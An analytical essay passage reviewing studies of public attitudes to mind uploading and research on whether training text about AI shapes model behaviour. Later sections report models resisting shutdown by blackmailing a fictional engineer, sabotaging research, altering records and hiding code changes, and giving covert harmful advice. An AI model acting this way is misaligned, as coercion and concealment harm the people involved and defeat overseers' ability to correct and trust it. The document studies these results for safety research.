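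There is less evidence on fear of death, which only Study 2 measured. People who were more anxious about death approved slightly more, by about 0.15 points for each point on the anxiety scale. When the model included the disgust scales, the estimate fell to 0.11 and was no longer statistically significant.

The paper also reports that people who condemn suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, and concludes that people don't see uploading as suicide. But it describes a scale on which higher scores mean greater acceptance of suicide, and higher scores went with greater approval of uploading. If that description is right, people who accepted suicide were more likely to approve of uploading, the reverse of the reported finding. The link also disappeared when the researchers added moral values to the model.

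In any case, participants had already read that the scientist wakes up. As with "I woke up in the machine", the author has decided that the character survives, and readers who go along with the story are judging a man who lived. Study 2 varied whether his heart stopped along with his brain and whether the story described his feelings afterwards. Neither change made a significant difference, but he woke up in every version. Study 1 varied whether he woke up in a computer, an android, an artificial brain or a chimpanzee. This made no significant difference either, but with about 40 people reading each version, the study could easily have missed a difference of half a point.

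### Implants, manipulators and the afterlife

In 2020, Mika Koverola and colleagues found that people who knew more science fiction were also more accepting of brain implants that improve thinking. *Treatments approved, boosts eschewed* (Koverola, Kunnari and colleagues, 2022) reports six later experiments that varied what such an implant did. People generally approved of implants that relieved an ailment, and even of implants that brought someone up to the best human performance, but they were less keen on implants that went beyond it. James Q. Wilson had guessed something similar about the public when he updated the story of Aylmer for the President's Council.

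*The dark path to eternal life* (Laakasuo et al., 2021) examined whether people with unpleasant personality traits favour mind uploading. Among 1,007 English-speaking adults, those who scored high on Machiavellianism, a disposition to manipulate others for one's own ends, viewed uploading more favourably. Psychopathy made no such difference. The paper says the result supports a worry among AI safety researchers that callous and selfish people would be the first to adopt uploading, and would abuse it. But participants were judging a scientist in a story, and someone can think he did nothing wrong without wanting to upload themselves. Utilitarian moral views, which many kind people hold, also mediated part of the link with Machiavellianism.

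*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) used the same 1,007 people's answers, so it isn't a second sample. Average approval was 4.58 out of 7 among people who thought the mind ends with the body, 4.21 among the uncertain and 3.91 among those who believed in some kind of afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the larger scheme of things also approved less. Perhaps they feel less need of a technological afterlife, though the study didn't test that. The researchers had the scientist's body die so that nobody would think there were two copies of him. The study therefore didn't measure opinions of the case that troubles philosophers most, in which the original survives.

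Science fiction may be less strongly linked to opinions about less exotic technologies. In *The shallow of your smile*, 303 people judged devices that change how a speaker's voice sounds. Familiarity with science fiction predicted acceptance, but with a coefficient of only 0.014. People accepted the devices fairly readily anyway, and those who cared more about purity were no more likely to object.

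### Does the reading cause the approval?

The 2023 paper says that exposure to science fiction "increases acceptance" of uploading. The studies of uploading don't show this, because the researchers measured people's interest in science fiction without changing it. People who already like the idea of living in a computer may seek out novels about it. Or something else, such as a liking for new technology, may lead people both to read science fiction and to approve of uploading.

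A third factor can produce a large difference by itself. Suppose half the population likes new technology and gives uploading an average of 5 out of 7, while the other half gives it 3. Suppose also that 60% of the first half and 20% of the second read science fiction, and that reading has no effect on anyone. Three quarters of the readers then come from the half that likes technology, but only a third of the non-readers do. The average scores are

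$$0.75 \times 5 + 0.25 \times 3 = 4.5 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac{1}{3} \times 5 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 3 \approx 3.7,$$

so readers approve more by 0.8 points although no book has changed anyone's mind.

Laakasuo and colleagues checked several other factors that might explain the link. In Study 1, none of six personality traits, including openness to experience, significantly predicted approval of mind uploading. This counts somewhat against the idea that open-minded people simply like both science fiction and uploading. But a liking for technology wasn't among the traits they measured.

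The correlation may also reflect how fans read science fiction, since the participants were responding to a short science fiction story. Fans accept the premise, expect scientists to experiment on themselves, and don't question whether the procedure was approved. They may therefore have judged this character leniently without having any unusual opinion about real uploading. One could test this by giving the same people a science fiction story about an unrelated invention and asking them a plain policy question about uploading. If fans were equally lenient towards the inventor in that story but no different on policy, the correlation would come from how they read.

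If reading does cause approval, familiarity might be the reason, since an idea that someone has met twenty times may no longer seem monstrous. Reading probably doesn't persuade people that uploading turns out well. "Learning to Be Me" ends with a man's brain being scraped out of his skull, and in the television series *Black Mirror* some uploaded people are imprisoned as servants, while others are reunited with lost lovers.

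### An experiment with two films

To find out whether stories change opinions, researchers have to assign the stories at random. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues did this with films about a different technology. Students watched either *Robot & Frank*, in which an ageing jewel thief befriends his service robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists and the inventor of a time machine. The analysis covered 56 people, who answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

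Those who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by a full point on a five-point scale, and most of that difference remained after two weeks. They were hardly more willing to use one, by 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, and neither difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the 0.16 figure is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

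Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the film increased acceptance indirectly. Viewers with a clearer idea of the robots tended to feel that robots fitted their own principles, and viewers who felt this way were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomly assigned only which film people saw, so these relationships are correlations, with the same weakness as those in the uploading studies. They suggest that a clearer idea of a technology might also put some people off.

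A similar experiment on uploading could randomly assign people to read, over several weeks, stories in which uploading goes well, stories in which it goes badly, science fiction with no uploads, or realistic fiction. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the genre matters, and comparing the first two would show whether the plot does. Each group would need stories by several writers, since otherwise the result might reflect one writer's skill. The researchers should ask about uploading later, in what looks like a separate survey with no story attached. If approval scores varied as much as they did in the 2023 study, they would need about 370 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. The experiment still wouldn't measure the effect of reading science fiction throughout childhood.

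### Facts that readers think they already knew

Experiments have shown more clearly that stories change beliefs about particular facts. In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) gave people short stories containing true and false statements about the real world, and soon afterwards gave them a general knowledge test. People used what they had read in their answers, including the errors, and did so more after reading a story repeatedly. They were aware of drawing on the stories, but reading a statement in a story also made them more likely to believe they had known it before the experiment, even when it was an error that people rarely gave otherwise.

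Warning readers about errors in stories doesn't seem to help much. In *Learning errors from fiction* (2006), students who had been warned relied on the stories just as much as those who hadn't. Making the stories easier to read, which should have left more attention for spotting mistakes, made no difference either. *Creating illusions of knowledge* (2013) found that people picked up errors from stories even on questions they had earlier answered correctly and with the highest confidence.

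Max Harms's confident remark at a party about who owns Disney World looks like a case of this. He had lost track of where he got the idea, rather than reasoning from a novel to a conclusion about the world. Advice about how to weigh fictional evidence doesn't help someone who doesn't know that the evidence is fictional.

Readers may absorb less false information from science fiction than from other fiction. Appel and colleagues describe an experiment by David Rapp and others in which people relied less on information from a fantastic story than from a more ordinary one, though they still relied on it. Perhaps a strange setting reminds readers to keep the story separate from what they believe about the real world. If so, a false statement about memory would be more likely to mislead readers in a realistic novel about a neurologist's marriage than in one set aboard a starship.

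These experiments concern questions whose answers people can look up. A reader might well pick up a wrong figure for the number of neurons in the brain from a novel about uploading, but that doesn't mean the novel would also convince them that an upload is the original person.

### Putting people in the future

Rahwan and colleagues proposed studying future technologies by simulating them, a method they call "science fiction science". They did so because of a dilemma David Collingridge described in 1980, that a technology is easiest to steer when nobody yet knows what it will do. Genetically modified food, for example, reached shops in the 1990s before companies or regulators understood what would bother the public about it, and the resulting mistrust has lasted for decades.

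The simplest simulation is a written description, like the story about the scientist. The Moral Machine project showed people pictures of unavoidable crashes and collected over 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should spare. Other researchers have used virtual reality, or have had a person secretly play a chatbot more advanced than anyone could yet build. In one study, participants took orders from a robot boss whose replies came from experimenters watching through cameras. The study measured obedience directly, which is better than asking people whether they would obey a robot.

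Because the method assigns participants at random to different versions of a simulation, it can show which feature of a technology changes their attitudes, stated intentions and behaviour inside the simulation. An experimenter could also use it to study uploading, by having participants exchange messages with somebody they believe to be an upload and telling half of them that the original person is still alive. The experimenter could then see whether this affects how much money participants share with the upload, or how readily they agree to switch it off. The results would be about how people treat uploads, and would be the same whether or not real uploads were conscious.

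Rahwan and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that such results would predict behaviour decades later. Participants may fail to imagine how they would react. The technology may develop differently from what the survey described, as when surveys asked about using nanotechnology to improve thinking, but nanotechnology didn't develop that way. Society may also change, as it did when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots.

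They also share Wilkes's worry about sketchy descriptions, and add that participants may fill the gaps with details from science fiction they know. In the studies of uploading, a *Black Mirror* viewer may have pictured a prison, while someone new to the idea pictured a desktop computer. A fuller description would reduce the problem, but participants would then be reacting more to the experimenter's vision of the future.

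Rahwan and colleagues recommend choosing technologies that have at least a small working prototype, with effects that appear quickly and don't transform everything at once. Some brain implants might qualify. Human uploading meets none of these criteria, and Rahwan and colleagues describe a similar case, treatments that would extend life by centuries, as too disruptive to study well.

Questionnaire answers also may not predict what people would do, because approving of a scientist in a story doesn't commit readers to being scanned themselves, paying for it or explaining it to their children. Someone who condemns the scientist today might sign up after relatives and colleagues have done it and seem happy, and a reader who rates him 7 out of 7 might back out just before surgery.

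## AI systems trained on stories about AI

Stories about AI can affect AI itself, whereas a novel about uploading can't change what an upload would be like. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, mostly from the internet. That text includes stories about machines like HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Developers then train the model to play a helpful assistant. In a situation that this later training didn't cover, the model may fall back on behaving like the AIs described in the earlier text.

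Researchers call an AI system aligned if it acts as people intend and misaligned if it works against them, for example by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. They use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for cases where a model becomes misaligned because its training text described misaligned AIs.

### Four models and 4,174 questions

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models from scratch on different sets of text. Each model was small by current standards, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The main stage, pretraining, used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. A shorter stage, midtraining, added 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.

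One model trained on all this text unfiltered. For another, a blocklist removed the 9.3% of the web text that was about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL. Two more trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1% machine-written documents. For one of them, these documents described AIs that misbehaved when the stakes were high, and for the other, AIs that behaved well.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Of the questions, 2,671 came from articles about AI safety, and for each of these, thousands of the machine-written documents described similar scenarios. The rest came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices. Its last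 column shows the results after post-training (the stage that turns a model into an assistant), with the model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

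Adding documents about aligned AIs made by far the largest difference. Post-training reduced the gap between the model trained on the added documents and the unfiltered one from 36 points to 25.

A model that guessed would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% is weak evidence that it was inclined to misbehave. That model also had the strongest tendency to pick an answer by its position, which pulls a score towards 50% when researchers average over both orders. Guessing can't explain the fall to 9%, or the rise in misaligned choices on the article questions to over 73% when the researchers added the documents about misaligned AIs only at the very end of training.

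Surprisingly, the model that had seen such documents throughout training behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers trained each variant only once. The models only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over many steps with real tools, something models of this size couldn't do. The post-training also left out the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that leading developers now use.

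### Whether the effect lasts

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI describes training a larger model, similar in size to its o4-mini, on some of the same documents (340 million tokens) and then extensively on mathematics, coding and other reasoning. Documents about aligned AIs still led to better answers on Tice and colleagues' questions than documents about misaligned AIs, but by a smaller margin. In tests where the model acted as an agent, neither kind made a significant difference on average. Tice and colleagues' laboratory now accepts, in *Announcing Geodesic Research*, that the method isn't "a one-size-fits-all solution" for models that go through a developer's full post-training.

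A small amount of later training can also reverse the effect. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI dispatchers assign crews to trading runs under an egalitarian charter. They trained a model on 190 million tokens about the charter, and then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 2% of the examples with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Yet when asked about the charter, the altered model endorsed it about as often as before. A model trained on stories of honest machines might likewise go on praising honesty after it had stopped being honest.

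Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, found a comparable split between what models said and how they behaved. They trained models on documents that presented cheating on training tasks as acceptable, hoping that a model which later learned to cheat wouldn't become misaligned in other ways. The models spoke well of cheating but still became broadly misaligned after learning to cheat.

### Fiction and everything else

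Most of these experiments are not specifically about fiction. Tice and colleagues' documents included science fiction passages and film summaries, but also research papers, news articles and textbook chapters, and their blocklist removed safety research as well as material about HAL. They also tested stories separately. One collection contained public-domain novels rewritten to include a virtuous AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn. These stories worked much less well than the documents about specific dangers. The researchers point out that much of a story is scenery and plot, and that the documents closely resembled the test questions. If they are right, a novel about a murderous robot may also do less harm than a blog post explaining exactly how an AI might deceive its developers.

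Stories can strongly affect a model when they closely match a situation it later faces, even if they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people giving advice. In 100 of them, somebody insults the adviser, who then gives subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations where the user insulted it and in none where the user stayed polite. When GPT-4.1 was trained only on harmless stories, it gave harmful advice in 0.9% of conversations with rude users.

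Models also imitate helpful characters more than dismissive ones. Researchers trained another model on stories in which helpful people start talking about bees when told not to do something, while dismissive people start talking about crows. The model showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. Making the characters AIs instead of humans didn't significantly increase the effect in preliminary experiments. An assistant may therefore learn more bad behavior from stories about helpful humans who do wrong than from stories about dismissive AIs.

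### Claude and the blackmail tests

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that models from several developers sometimes used blackmail in invented scenarios. In one, a model processes company emails showing that a man called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Anthropic's May 2026 post *Teaching Claude why*, the company's model Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

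Anthropic considered two main explanations. Either post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour came from pretraining and post-training had failed to remove it. Anthropic now thinks the second is largely responsible. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the technical version of the post, explains that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, whereas the tests had the model use tools and act by itself. It also reports a related test about sabotaging cancer research, in which Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude.

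In their interpretation, the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story, drifted away from the Claude character and did what it expected an AI in such a story to do. They write that it "most likely" learned these expectations from science fiction. That is an inference, unlike the effect of the name, which was measured. Nobody trained a version of Claude without science fiction to see whether it would still resort to blackmail. The expectations might have come from safety researchers' essays about AIs that resist shutdown, or from thrillers about desperate people.

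Anthropic then tried to change the expectations. A model wrote stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. Training on 14 million tokens of these stories significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests, even though the stories weren't about blackmail. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In separate comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to other documents reduced blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. When Anthropic then trained models by reinforcement learning, those that had started with the constitutional documents continued to behave better than those that hadn't.

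The success of these stories is only weak evidence that other stories caused the problem, because training can correct a behavior that came from somewhere else. The new stories also narrated the AI's reasons for behaving well, and many showed it setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure which of these features the method needs.

Other results suggest that the reasons for behaving well matter more than the fiction. Training Claude on examples of refusing to misbehave in similar scenarios reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but examples that also discussed ethics and values reduced it to 3%. A much smaller set of chats, in which Claude advised users about their own moral dilemmas, worked equally well. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) also substantially reduced this kind of misbehaviour by training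 on documents that discussed the principles a model should follow.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. The stories can't fully explain this result, because Anthropic changed much else in its training. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, but Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A later post on Anthropic's research blog describes AI agents in other simulated workplaces altering records and hiding a change to code.

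### Reasoning from goals or imitating stories

One explanation of the blackmail is that the model reasoned from its goal. Like the argument that agents keep their goals, this doesn't depend on what the goal is, since an agent that has been switched off can do little to achieve anything. The other explanation is that the model imitated stories in which a threatened character fights back. The two predict different things:

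| Change | If the model reasons from its goal | If the model imitates stories |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown no longer interferes with the goal | It stops resisting | It may still resist, because the scene looks the same |
| The AI in the scenario has a new name | Little changes | Behaviour may change, because the name suggests a different character |
| Training adds stories about well-behaved AIs | Little changes, unless the stories alter its goals | It resists less |
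| Training adds documents about misaligned AIs | Little changes, unless they alter its goals | It resists more |
| Only a method found in no story would work | A capable model finds it | It tries a familiar method |

Imitation is the better explanation for the name test and the stories about admirable AIs. But someone who favours the first explanation can reply that safety training gave the character called Claude different goals, and that the stories did the same for AI characters in general.

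The results for documents about misaligned AIs are mixed. When Tice and colleagues added such documents late in training, the model behaved worse, as we would expect if it simply imitated the AIs in them. In OpenAI's version of the blackmail test, however, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs behaved better than a model trained on neither kind, though not as well as the one trained on documents about aligned AIs. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have drawn the model's attention to alignment, however the AIs in them behaved.

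The model's written reasoning is weak evidence for the first explanation. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, because an imitator would probably have written much the same thing. In one transcript, the model wrote that its assigned goal was to serve American interests and that "my decommissioning would end my ability to do so". Omohundro would predict almost exactly this reasoning, but fictional computers also explain themselves this way, as do the imaginary AIs in safety papers, including Omohundro's.

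A model also doesn't need science fiction to imitate a struggle for survival. *Story Imprinting* cites a 2023 study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated which training documents had most influenced a model's statement that it didn't want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a human struggling to survive in the desert. Removing every mention of robots from the training text could leave that document in.

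Both explanations can be true. A model might imitate a character it learned from stories, one who reasons from goals, and that reasoning might identify Kyle's affair as useful. The Next Web (2026) remarked that a model only playing an evil AI is not very far from being one. The harm to Kyle would be the same either way, but the difference matters to developers. If imitation explains most of the behaviour, better training text should help a great deal. If reasoning from goals explains most of it, more capable models may find ways of resisting that no story contains, and stories will help only if they change the models' goals.

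I think the evidence so far suggests that imitation plays a large role in the models Anthropic tested. It is much weaker evidence about future systems that learn mainly from rewards for completing long tasks.

### When a machine behaves like a film

The blackmail is weaker evidence that the films were right than a reader may think, because a model may also resist shutdown after learning from stories in which machines do so. Let $H$ be the claim that any capable agent with a goal will tend to resist being shut down, whatever text it learned from, and suppose a reader gives it a probability of 20%. Suppose also that a model has a 90% chance of resisting in such a test if $H$ is true, and a 60% chance if $H$ is false, because of those stories. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so seeing a model resist raises the probability of $H$ only to 27%.

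Suppose a model had learned from text in which nobody, human or machine, ever fought to stay alive. If $H$ is false, little would lead such a model to resist, so the chance that it does might be 5%. The same behaviour would then have a likelihood ratio of 18 and raise the probability of $H$ to 82%. These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases comes entirely from whether the model could have copied the behaviour.

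Behaviour that resembles a story doesn't independently confirm the story if the story helped to produce it. Similar results from several companies' models add less evidence than they seem to, because those models learned from much the same internet. The blackmail is still strong evidence that models trained this way can be dangerous, which is a more urgent concern than whether the story was right for anyone deciding whether to let one handle company email.

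Tice and colleagues' filtered model is a step towards the better test, and it chose misaligned actions less often. But its training text still included many descriptions of people fighting to survive, and the model was too small to plan a blackmail attempt.

### Science fiction as an exam for robots

Developers can also use stories about bad machines to test real AI systems. In *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) had Google's Gemini model recall 824 works, including films, novels and 95 scientific books, and list important decisions that an AI or robot made in them. Gemini turned these decisions into 9,056 questions with alternative answers. In one, HAL has killed one astronaut and must decide whether to let another back into the ship.

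Three people judged 264 of the answers, from 51 questions, and agreed completely about 189. On those 189, the fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2% of the time. Gemini's verdicts matched it 79.4% of the time without written rules and up to 95.8% with them. Gemini's two figures aren't directly comparable, because without rules it judged whether an answer was desirable, and with rules it had the easier task of judging whether the answer broke one. The 95.8% came from a machine-revised version of Asimov's Three Laws. A list of rules that Gemini had derived from other science fiction reached 94.2%.

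This use of fiction requires only that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, even if the plots are unlikely. The genre still affects the rules. Gemini derived a rule against violence towards humans "unless in immediate self-defense" from *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that introduced the word "robot". The exception makes sense in a play about a robot uprising but would be alarming in a household robot, and an automatic revision closed the loophole. Sermanet and colleagues also acknowledge that science fiction is prone to what Bostrom called good-story bias.

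Their analysis also raises a small difficulty for the imitation theory. Gemini attributed only 5.1% of the fictional machines' bad decisions to self-preservation and 14.8% to misunderstood instructions. A model that copied fictional AIs in these proportions would misunderstand its instructions more often than it acted to preserve itself. The labels are rough, though, and the blackmail scenario resembles the survival stories much more closely than it resembles the others.

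Sermanet and colleagues also infer from Gemini's good answers that a broadly intelligent AI is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips, because it would understand that nobody wanted that. But Gemini was only judging actions, and a model can recognize that an action is wrong and still take it. In Anthropic's transcript, the model wrote that using Kyle's affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", and then decided that the stakes were high enough to justify it.
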